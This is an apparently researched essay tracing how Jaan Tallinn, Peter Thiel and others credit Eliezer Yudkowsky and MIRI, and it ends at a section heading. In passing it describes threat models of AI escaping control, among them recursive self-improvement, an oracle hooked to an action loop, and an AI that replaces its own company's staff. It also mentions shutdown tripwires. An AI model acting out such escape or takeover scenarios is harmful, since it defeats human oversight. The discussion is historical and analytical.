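# Public credit given to Eliezer Yudkowsky by AI donors and AI company leaders

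## Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and the people who credit him

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher who has argued for more than two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. He left school after eighth grade, never attended university, and taught himself the subjects he writes about. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He has never run an AI company, and his institute has never produced a leading AI system, but several wealthy donors and founders of AI companies have said in public that he changed their minds, introduced people to funders, or helped start the race to build the technology he warns against.

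These statements make quite different claims, so they have to be checked in different ways. Judging them requires knowing what Yudkowsky was arguing and how future donors and founders came across his arguments.

### The ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across a broad range of areas. Yudkowsky's early work was about the transition from AGI to superintelligence, especially the possibility that it could happen quickly.

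The mechanism he had in mind is recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI is good enough at programming to improve its own design. The improved version is a better programmer, so it can find improvements that its predecessor would have missed, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a reason to expect such a loop in machines even though nothing like it happens in people. Engineers can redesign software and add computing power quickly, while evolution changes brains slowly and within tight biological limits. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig objected in their standard textbook that if the hardest problems have strict limits on how efficiently any program can solve them, extra intelligence may bring smaller and smaller gains, and the explosion may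 never come.

Yudkowsky came to see superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thought a system that quickly surpassed its makers might leave them no chance to correct its goals. "Friendly AI" was his early name for an advanced AI whose goals are safe for humanity. Researchers now call the problem of building one "alignment".

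The word "Singularity" in the institute's name has since picked up other meanings. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied out an explanation from the period: the Singularity is the moment when technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence, and the name comes from the centre of a black hole, where existing models of physics break down. The same text put the event "in the next few years or decades". This was a bold claim in 2004, and it bears on the later claims of credit because it presented AGI as something a person then living might help to build.

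### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a smarter-than-human mind himself. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at seventeen, and a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the steps needed to get from the world of 2000 to the creation of such a mind. The plan relied on a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide on its own what to do next.

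Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who shared these hopes, founded the institute with Yudkowsky on 27 July 2000 and paid for its early work. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024) that the founders had assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality, so the sooner a superintelligence arrived the better, and nobody needed to worry about its goals. When Yudkowsky looked into the matter, he decided he had been completely wrong. Bourgon dates the institute's change of direction to around 2003, while MIRI's history page dates it to 2000–2003.

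Records from the time show that Yudkowsky's change of view was less clear-cut. In April 2001 he announced the institute's new tax-exempt status on the news site of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. He listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects and wrote that the institute was starting to "evangelize" it to other AI projects. He also wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI. He was therefore already concerned about an AI's goals, but the ambition to build one continued for years afterward.

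The institute's tax filings point the same way. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology, collects the successive mission statements:

| Years | Mission stated in the filings |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI, and foster a research community around it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology |
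| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, building it only "as necessary" |

In its middle period, the institute also supported AGI development in practice. It employed the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel as director of research from 2007, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in the project.

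Between about 2005 and 2010, the institute treated AGI as achievable and worth working on, but deadly if done carelessly. Listeners could come away convinced of the danger, the opportunity, or both, so it is unsurprising that some gave money to safety research and others founded companies.

### How people came across him

Yudkowsky's audience grew mostly through blogs. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book about rationality to attract them. He first published the book as blog posts. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors of judgment, and Yudkowsky became its other main writer. In February 2009 he used his posts to seed LessWrong, a community blog where readers could also publish. By April he had finished a series of several hundred posts on reasoning,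 science, ethics and AI, which readers call the Sequences.

The institute valued LessWrong partly as a place to recruit, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors first came into contact with it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015.

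Some followers of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, had asked for its opinion of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says in reply that everything its writer knew about the issue came from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and talks with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's blogs had brought the subject to professional advisers on giving, but not that they had convinced the writer of anything.

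The other channel was the Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute organised from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first was held at Stanford University in May 2006, and later ones were held in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. The programme covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI safety, and the speakers included sceptics and popular writers as well as believers. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were then founding the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. They met Thiel, who later invested in the company, around the time of that Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012.

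In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The LessWrong essay *The Singularity Wars* explains that the two organisations are easy to confuse, especially because Kurzweil was active in both. The institute changed its name the next month and shifted from public outreach to mathematical research.

### What Yudkowsky wants now

In 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) recounts that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in a post that was ostensibly an April Fools' joke. His reason was that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

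The public reaction to ChatGPT gave Yudkowsky and his colleagues a different kind of hope. In March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. MIRI then moved most of its effort from research to policy and communications. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

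In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Its central claim, as quoted by The Decoder, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Two months later *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposed a treaty to prevent this outcome. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or malicious use.

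In a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) listed praise from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kraus, as the review's title indicates, thinks the book's argument depends on unsettled questions. MIRI has continued its campaign. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), by the middle of 2026 it was publishing AI news and commentary every day and had argued in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* that the United States should lead a global halt, and the book had editions in seven languages besides English.

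Yudkowsky, whom the head of OpenAI credits with speeding up AGI, wants governments to stop anyone from building it, but he does not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon wrote in the 2024 update that MIRI would think it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would rather people first enhanced human intelligence and left alignment to those smarter successors.

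On its history page, MIRI claims a central part in creating the field of alignment research and admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It does not take credit there for the AI companies.

### Three kinds of credit

Public praise of Yudkowsky tends to combine several claims. In a single sentence of *The end is nigh*, an article in the *Spectator*, Alton says that Yudkowsky played a part in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called him "critical in the decision" to start the company. These are separate claims, and a document confirming the introduction would not confirm Altman's remark.

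*Credit for persuading* is a speaker's claim that Yudkowsky changed the speaker's own mind. Tallinn gives this kind of credit when he says that reading Yudkowsky's essays convinced him that AI could be an existential risk. Tallinn is the best source on what changed his mind. Still, people can remember events as neater than they were, and they like a good conversion story, so it helps to find an email or a donation from the month in question.

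*Credit for connecting* is a claim that Yudkowsky or his institute brought particular people and money together, as in the DeepMind example. The speaker is only one witness, since an introduction involves at least three people, who may each remember it differently. Emails, conference programmes and investment papers often contain evidence of it too. When accounts conflict, fame doesn't make one person's version more reliable. The introduction may also have made little difference, since two people who move in the same small circles may well have met anyway.

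*Credit for causing* is a claim that Yudkowsky brought about something large, such as a company or faster progress towards AGI. It is a claim about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him. Altman helped to found OpenAI and can report what its founders read and discussed. He can't tell from memory alone whether they would have founded it without Yudkowsky, because that depends on other people's motives, who had money to spend, and how fast the research was moving anyway. Altman is also an informed observer of whether Yudkowsky sped up the whole field, but he has no special authority on that question.

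The table below sorts the main speakers. If the first clear record of a speaker is an act or a criticism, the table gives the date of that act or criticism.

| Speaker | Role | Main statement, or first dated act | Kind of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype; donor to AI safety work | Accounts from 2011 onwards | Persuading |
| Peter Thiel | Investor; early donor to the institute | Matching gift, December 2005 to February 2006 | Persuading, expressed first in money |
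| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of GiveWell | Critique of the institute, May 2012 | Persuading, in part and only later |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Later recollections of the August 2010 Summit | Connecting |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Post of February 2023 | Mostly causing, with the other two mixed in |

Unlike the others, Karnofsky first appears in the record as a critic. His 2012 post explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors, so any credit he gave afterwards is harder to attribute to loyalty. The accounts also differ in how soon after the events they were given. Altman was writing more than seven years after the founding of OpenAI and more than twelve years after the Summit where DeepMind's founders met Thiel, while Tallinn was telling his story by 2011, only a couple of years after the events in it.

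## How Jaan Tallinn says he was persuaded

Tallinn's earliest account comes from a phone call on 10 May 2011 with Karnofsky, who was trying to work out what the Singularity Institute had achieved. In the notes that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together afterwards, Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, and that it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He did not say when this happened, name an essay or describe a moment when he was persuaded.

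He has told the story at greater length since. He gave one version to the online magazine Edge around 2015 and another on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference in San Francisco, in 2018. The most detailed version is in *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile in Popular Science's winter 2018 issue, though the reporter tells most of it. Tallinn has also appeared more than once on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024), released on 2 May, does not include the story, but it appears again in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), which Hsu recorded in Berkeley in late April and released on 21 May.

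| Account | When he found Yudkowsky | What he read | What he gives credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Tallinn, May 2011 | No date | No text named | Pointing out the problem (credit to the institute) |
| Edge, about 2015 | During the 2009 Skype lawsuit | "The writings" | The argument that AI will not turn out well by default |
| Conference talk, 2018 | No date | Posts on *Overcoming Bias* | A clear case for recursive self-improvement |
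| Popular Science, winter 2018 | 2007 | "Staring into the Singularity", then more than 1,000 other pieces | Convincing him that superintelligence could threaten human existence |
| Manifold, May 2024 | Not discussed | Not discussed | Yudkowsky does not come up |
| Manifold, May 2026 | 2008, or perhaps 2007 | About 1,000 essays, from *Overcoming Bias* | Bringing him into the topic |

In the three fullest accounts (*Edge*, *Popular Science* and the 2026 podcast), Tallinn finds the writings while looking for something to do after Skype. Nobody from the institute seeks him out, and he writes to Yudkowsky himself. If that is right, his interest did not come from a fundraising pitch or a mutual friend. He is also consistent on the main point, that machines more capable than people will not be safe unless somebody works to make them so.

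The accounts differ on when Tallinn started reading, which text caught his interest, and whether the reading or a later meeting persuaded him.

Tallinn's silence in the 2024 Manifold episode probably means little, because he and Hsu spent it on the pace of progress and what governments might do. He touched on the history of the subject only when Hsu asked how ordinary people could help. He said the concern can be traced back to Alan Turing, but that it "really kind of picked up like a decade ago". That would be about 2014, five years after he had started giving money, so he was presumably thinking of when the subject became widely known.

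### Fitting the dates together

The 2009 date comes from the timing of a lawsuit over Skype. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005, but he kept working there. In 2009 Skype's founders and the private equity firms that had bought into the company fought over the licensing of some of its technology. Tallinn was on the opposite side from Skype, which hampered his daily work there, and when he came back half a year later the company had moved on without him. He told Edge that during the dispute he was already looking for other important things to do, and "ended up reading" Yudkowsky.

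The history of *Overcoming Bias* can partly check Tallinn's dates. The blog opened in November 2006, so he could have found Yudkowsky there in any of the years he mentions. But Yudkowsky made his fullest case for rapid self-improvement late in his time on the blog, in an argument with Hanson mainly in the last weeks of 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later presented that argument as a book, using "foom" for the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted. If this was the clear statement of the argument that Tallinn remembers, he cannot have read it in 2007. The amount of material also suggests a later date, since Tallinn and *Popular Science* both put it at a thousand pieces or more, and Yudkowsky had been blogging for only about a year at the end of 2007.

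One chronology fits all the accounts if each is read a little loosely. On this schedule, Tallinn would have found the essay at the very end of 2007 or in 2008, collected the blog posts and read them through 2008 and into 2009, then written to Yudkowsky and met him in 2009. The lawsuit would have given him time to read more and a reason to think about leaving Skype. What he told *Edge* would then merge the start of his reading with the period when it came to matter to him. The *Popular Science* date is possible but tight. The magazine reports that he read for most of a year, sent an email when he finished, and flew to California soon after, so a meeting in 2009 makes it hard to date the discovery much before the end of 2007.

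The firmest date is the year of the meeting, 2009. Tallinn gave that year to *Edge* and again on the 2026 podcast, where he also said he had started "seventeen years ago". The *Popular Science* reporter dined with Tallinn in Cambridge when Tallinn was 46 and put the dinner nine years after the meeting, which also gives 2009. However, all of this rests on the two men's memories. The email would settle the year, but *Popular Science* quoted it without a date.

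Recollections like these are often off by a year or so. Nathan Labenz, who moderated the 2018 conference talk, said Tallinn had appeared at the Singularity Summit eight years earlier, but Tallinn spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits. In 2026 Tallinn himself hesitated between two years, which is easier to trust than a confident date would be.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile for *Fortune*, wrote that Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns", but he seems to have the order backwards. The quoted words are Kahn's own rather than Tallinn's. DeepMind's founders were still setting up the company in 2010, a year after Tallinn met Yudkowsky, and Tallinn recalls knowing Demis Hassabis only since about 2011. By May 2011, Tallinn was already telling Karnofsky that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits.

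An uncertainty of a year or two makes it harder to tell which of Yudkowsky's writings persuaded Tallinn, because Yudkowsky recommended opposite things in his early and later work. It does not weaken the claim that Yudkowsky persuaded him.

### An essay that welcomed the singularity

*Popular Science* opens its profile with the first lines of "Staring into the Singularity", which summarise the history of life, brains, civilisation and computers and end with "In less than thirty years, it will end." The magazine says that "it" is human civilisation and that the author was predicting the end of humanity. A reader of the profile would naturally take the essay for a warning.

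Yudkowsky meant the essay as an invitation when he published it in 1996. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message announcing it to a mailing list, he told readers it contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay was meant to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after they arrived. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described how he first came across the idea. He had borrowed *True Names*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, from a library and found a sentence about a point in history where extrapolation breaks down. He thought Vinge was right, and he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the essay a few months after reading Vinge.

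The essay does contain the mechanism that Tallinn later found convincing. It starts with computers that double in speed every two years while humans do the research. AIs running on those computers then take over the work. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory speed passes every finite limit within four years, and only the laws of physics can stop it.

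When Yudkowsky wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, he still believed in this mechanism but no longer welcomed it. So the essay could have given Tallinn his excitement, and perhaps his first idea of an intelligence explosion, but the warning he describes to *Edge* must have come mostly from the later posts. His 2018 talk supports this, because he says there that he read the argument on the blog.

Tallinn's program put the writings in chronological order. If it also included the older pieces from outside the blog, he would have seen Yudkowsky's views change as he read.

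In his own interviews, Tallinn mentions "writings" or the blog but does not name "Staring into the Singularity". The essay's central place in the story comes from *Popular Science*. He may well have told the reporter about it, and it may well have been the first thing he read. But the profile, which begins with a prophecy of doom and ends with a donor trying to prevent it, probably simplifies what happened. Tallinn was more likely persuaded through a long course of reading that began with an enthusiastic essay Yudkowsky no longer agreed with.

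### From reading to giving

Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias* were mixed in with Hanson's, in what seemed to Tallinn a random order. Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that he wrote software to extract Yudkowsky's posts and sort them by date. Yudkowsky liked to add cryptic links, so the software annotated each one to help Tallinn decide whether to click it. It also cut off each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. According to Popular Science, it formatted the results for Tallinn's iPhone, and he spent "the better part of a year" reading them.

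The two descriptions are about eight years apart and agree on the collecting and sorting. Tallinn wrote a program to read Yudkowsky's work and then read it for months, which took more effort than praise and shows that he took Yudkowsky seriously well before any money changed hands.

Tallinn then sent the email, parts of which *Popular Science* quotes. He introduces himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype" and agrees that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence is "one of the top tasks for humanity". The quotes are all in lower case, as are his 2011 emails to Karnofsky. The email is the closest thing to a record from the time in any of the accounts, and it implies that he accepted the main point before he met Yudkowsky.

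The accounts differ slightly on why Tallinn wrote when he did. In *Popular Science*, he sends the email after finishing the last of the essays. On the 2026 podcast, he sends it because he noticed that "this man can write faster than I can read", which suggests that he never finished. The podcast version sounds more like a polished joke, but it is also plausible, since Yudkowsky was posting very often.

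Tallinn and Yudkowsky met at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, when Tallinn was in the area for other meetings. They talked alone for four hours. Yudkowsky told *Popular Science* that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he called very rare. Tallinn said in 2026 that after the meeting he was "sold" and knew he had to do something. He seems to have agreed with Yudkowsky's ideas before they met, then decided to act after they talked.

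Tallinn began by writing the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000, a small sum for someone who had sold founding shares in Skype. His later gifts were much larger. *Popular Science* put the total at more than $600,000 by winter 2018. An earlier edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, the institute's public list of donors, gave his total as $1,085,447. By 30 April 2026, MIRI listed it as $1,631,447 and ranked him fourth among its supporters of the past five years.

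That figure may overstate Tallinn's own giving because MIRI includes matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted. It may instead understate his giving because some of his money has gone through other organisations. MIRI separately lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant data, lists Tallinn as the source of the money for the fund's grants to MIRI in the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2021. MIRI also lists $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn was using by 2018 to help organise his giving. If all the money from both organisations had come from him, his total would be about $6.1 million. The true total is probably well above the figure beside his name but below $6.1 million.

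The growth in Tallinn's giving also reflects his view of the institute's work and of how little time was left, so the first $5,000 is the best evidence of the effect of Yudkowsky's writing. Tallinn told the 2018 audience that he gave seed money to promising people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more if they stayed and were productive. By then, according to *Popular Science*, he was supporting 11 organisations working on AI safety, including the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to which he gave more than $310,000. He had also decided in 2017 to increase all his giving, because he thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive human-level AI and saw no point in holding on to money until it became worthless.

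### What he gives Yudkowsky credit for

Tallinn's claims for the institute in 2011 were narrow. Karnofsky had asked whether it had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI safe. Tallinn answered that he had only limited knowledge of its research output, but that it had alerted him to the problem. He also thought the Singularity Summit was a useful place to spread these ideas. He wanted to see more research, and suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He was speaking to a charity evaluator about a group he supported, and had every reason to exaggerate its achievements. Because he didn't, his statement that the institute alerted him to the problem is more believable.

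The emails Karnofsky and Tallinn exchanged after the call are better evidence of what Tallinn had learned than the later interviews. Karnofsky had raised the possibility of an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions and never acts. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and came back the next day with three possibilities. The oracle might be too weak to predict what changes to its own code would do, and so not very dangerous. It might be able to predict the effects and make the changes, which would set off recursive self-improvement. Or it might be able to improve itself but refrain. Tallinn thought this third case was unstable, because anyone could attach a simple program that kept asking the oracle how to reach some goal and then carried out the answers. He thought the second case was more likely than the third, since the easiest way to build a superintelligent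 program is to let its early versions help build later ones.

During this exchange Tallinn sent Karnofsky a link to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky's essay about how badly things go when a powerful device grants a wish literally. So in 2011 Tallinn was using Yudkowsky's arguments and could extend them to a case he had not met before. But when Karnofsky pressed him on the essay, he said he was not "too well versed on the intricacies" and hoped to put the question to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom the following week.

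In 2018, when asked which early arguments had persuaded him most, Tallinn named recursive self-improvement. He said he believed I. J. Good had first formulated the argument in 1965, but that he had read it on *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky was making it "in a very clear manner that I bought into".

Yudkowsky and his institute divide the credit the same way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its summary of the institute's purpose with Good's proposal. Good had also seen the danger. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's contribution was to treat that condition as the hardest part of the problem and to write about it at length where Tallinn, a programmer in Estonia,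 could find it. Tallinn might have come across Good's idea elsewhere, but he came to it through Yudkowsky, more than forty years after Good published it.

Tallinn says his programming background helped him judge the argument. It had taught him what it means for an idea to be fully specified, and how often a programmer is wrong just before running the code. He looked for a bug in the reasoning of what he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", and if he could not find one, he gave the argument some probability. This is his own account, and most people prefer to believe that they changed their minds for good reasons. The 2011 emails partly support it, since in them he works on an objection overnight and returns with a more careful position.

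The same habit has since led him partly away from the view that first convinced him. By 2018 he took seriously a rival possibility, that AI built with deep learning might reach human level without humans or the AI itself understanding how it worked. Such a system could not rewrite itself overnight in a laboratory, but it could still destabilise the world because humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet. He told the audience that he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". He said "absolutely" when asked whether the early arguments still carried weight with him.

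In 2026 Tallinn's favourite warning was about AI that can sustain itself without humans. He described an AI company that automates job after job until it has replaced its chief executive and carries on developing AI with nobody in it. He also thought that a system barely able to survive on its own might do massive damage before anyone built a superintelligence, so events could unfold quite differently from the predictions. When Manifold asked whom he respected in the field, he first named the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He then named Yudkowsky, who he said had sometimes been a controversial figure but was "the guy who kind of brought me into this topic". He said he had not seen Yudkowsky be completely off base about anything, and called this unfortunate.

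### Lending his name to the arguments

Once Tallinn had accepted the arguments, he tried to make them respectable. He told Edge that he repackaged them in his own words and used his "street credibility" as a founder of Skype to give talks and get meetings. He chose this work partly because hardly anyone was working on existential risk, so he expected his efforts to count for more. He considered global warming and inequality important too, but did not think he could make much difference to either.

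The repackaging was deliberate. Before talking to people about AI, Tallinn sometimes asks whether they have children and whether they can program. He can point out to parents that their children are part of humanity, which makes it harder for them to muse that humanity may not deserve to survive. He can talk to programmers about AI directly as a computer program, but has to use metaphors with everyone else. The *Popular Science* reporter watched him try several of these over dinner at a Cambridge college. When an older guest objected that an AI would need a body to take over the world, Tallinn replied that he could do a lot of damage himself from a basement with an internet connection. By 2018 he was also trying out the idea of AI as an environmental risk. A machine doesn't need the narrow range of temperatures that keeps people alive, and he thought governments that disagreed about human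 rights could still agree to protect that range.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, is the clearest example of someone persuaded by Tallinn's reputation. In 2012 Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tallinn gave close to $200,000 to start it. The centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons, which Tallinn described to *Popular Science* as "gateway drugs" that bring people in before they hear about AI. At the 2018 conference Tallinn recalled an article that Price had written for the *New York Times*. Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, and by his own account began to take them seriously because someone known for being practical in software did.

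Tallinn was reporting Price's words from memory, to a friendly audience, and they flatter Tallinn. Price had heard the case before, but it moved him only when a founder of Skype made it. Yudkowsky had no degree and no well-known product, but his reasoning was enough for Tallinn, who could check it himself and had a year to spend on it. Yudkowsky therefore influenced the Cambridge centre indirectly, and Tallinn has a fair claim to a good share of the credit.

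Tallinn was already endorsing the institute in the 2011 call. When Karnofsky wondered how to assess a team with few technical credentials, Tallinn said he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that the institute's people were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that had to be solved before anyone could build AGI safely. He added that the world needed many more such groups and that he knew of only two to five.

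Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers ought to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Coming from someone at Google, the remark would have impressed a sceptical listener in 2011, but we have it second-hand from Tallinn, a supporter of the institute who was answering doubts about whether it had achieved anything. Looks was also only advising developers to listen, which does not mean that he or Google had changed any plans. Just before quoting him, Tallinn had told Karnofsky that the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem at all.

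## What other donors credited him with, and what they say now

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, began funding the institute in 2005, four years before Tallinn met Yudkowsky. He put up $100,000 to match other donations in a drive that ended in February 2006, and $200,000 for another in May 2007. He also joined the advisory board. In 2021, MIRI's public donor list listed his foundation's total as a little over $1.6 million.

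For a while the institute depended heavily on Thiel. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, they said it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of the total.

A gift shows that the donor wanted something to exist, but not who persuaded him or whether he needed persuading. According to Timelines, the institute gained Thiel as a donor and "enthusiastic endorser" under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, so Emerson may deserve part of the credit. Thiel was also backing other improbable projects. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-ageing research, and by 2011 he had given about $1.25 million to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to found self-governing communities on the ocean. His own words are better evidence of what he thought he was funding, and he has given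 two very different accounts.

### What Thiel said while he was paying

Thiel gave his early account in September 2007, when Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine *Reason* interviewed him between sessions of the second Singularity Summit. In the interview, published as *Technology Is at the Center*, Bailey asked why he supported the institute, and Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he liked to give to causes that would benefit everybody but that no market would pay for, often because the results were 20 to 40 years away, and he thought the institute was a great example.

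He didn't mention Yudkowsky or describe being converted. He considered the Singularity possible but couldn't estimate its probability. He thought it might come through computers, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that AI might be centuries away if computer chips stopped improving. This was much less specific than Yudkowsky's forecast of an AI that rewrites itself.

Bailey also asked about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel agreed there were dangers, but he argued that if virtuous people gave these technologies up, evil people would develop them, and that a worldwide ban would require "a totalitarian world-state". He thought the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard".

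But Bailey writes in the introduction to the interview that the institute's chief goal is to make sure smarter-than-human machines will be friendly to humans. Thiel evidently saw no conflict between speed and safety, and the institute saw little either in 2007, when Goertzel was directing its research.

### What Thiel says now

By 2022 Thiel spoke of the institute with disappointment. On 4 November that year he gave a talk called "The End of the Future" at Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference*, and about two months later he repeated parts of it at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. At Stanford he recalled that the institute's people had set out to build the most important technology in history and to make sure it was friendly. He said that around 2015 he realised they "didn't seem to be working that hard on the AGI anymore" and had become more pessimistic.

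In the Oxford version, which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel said the institute had once "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" but had decayed into something like an escapist camp at Burning Man, the desert festival. He said it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, to "something Luddite".

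Thiel took Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 as final confirmation of his suspicion. He read part of it to the Oxford audience and replied that people who won't try very hard don't deserve to die with much dignity. Yudkowsky was complaining about humanity as a whole, but Thiel treated the complaint as the institute's admission about itself.

The records from the time support part of Thiel's account. He was right that he had funded people who meant to build AGI. The institute's stated mission then included developing AGI, and in February 2011 its staff still told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a team to build a Friendly AI, which could eventually cost several million dollars a year. By 2013 the institute had become less keen on the idea, and Thiel could easily have noticed the change two years later. According to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing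 with China* (2024), he was still on good enough terms with this circle in 2013 to speak at the first summit for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken up AI risk as a cause.

But the institute became cautious earlier than Thiel implies. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky suggested that it could prove its ability by developing products such as speech recognition. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission". They said this after a year in which Thiel had given the institute $250,000, so he was already funding people who would hold back AGI research they thought unsafe. He told the Stanford audience that he had been involved "peripherally", though he had supplied at least a third of the institute's income for a year.

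Thiel may never have relied on the institute to build AGI. A comment on *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class*, a LessWrong post about a course he taught at Stanford, describes him as perhaps the institute's main donor and also an investor in Vicarious, a startup trying to build AGI. He invested in DeepMind too. After another lecture, someone asked him whether he feared AI as much as Elon Musk did. According to the transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he answered that he was "super pro-technology in all its forms", and that the arrival of general AI would be a political question more than an economic one, like aliens landing. The person who posted the transcript thought Thiel believed AGI was very distant.

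Thiel did later give the institute some credit. At Stanford he described its people as the leading thinkers among those who had pushed AGI for 20 years, and as "fairly important in the whole Silicon Valley ecosystem". These remarks are about their effect on other people. Unlike Tallinn, Thiel never says in these statements that he changed his mind because of Yudkowsky.

### From disappointment to the Antichrist

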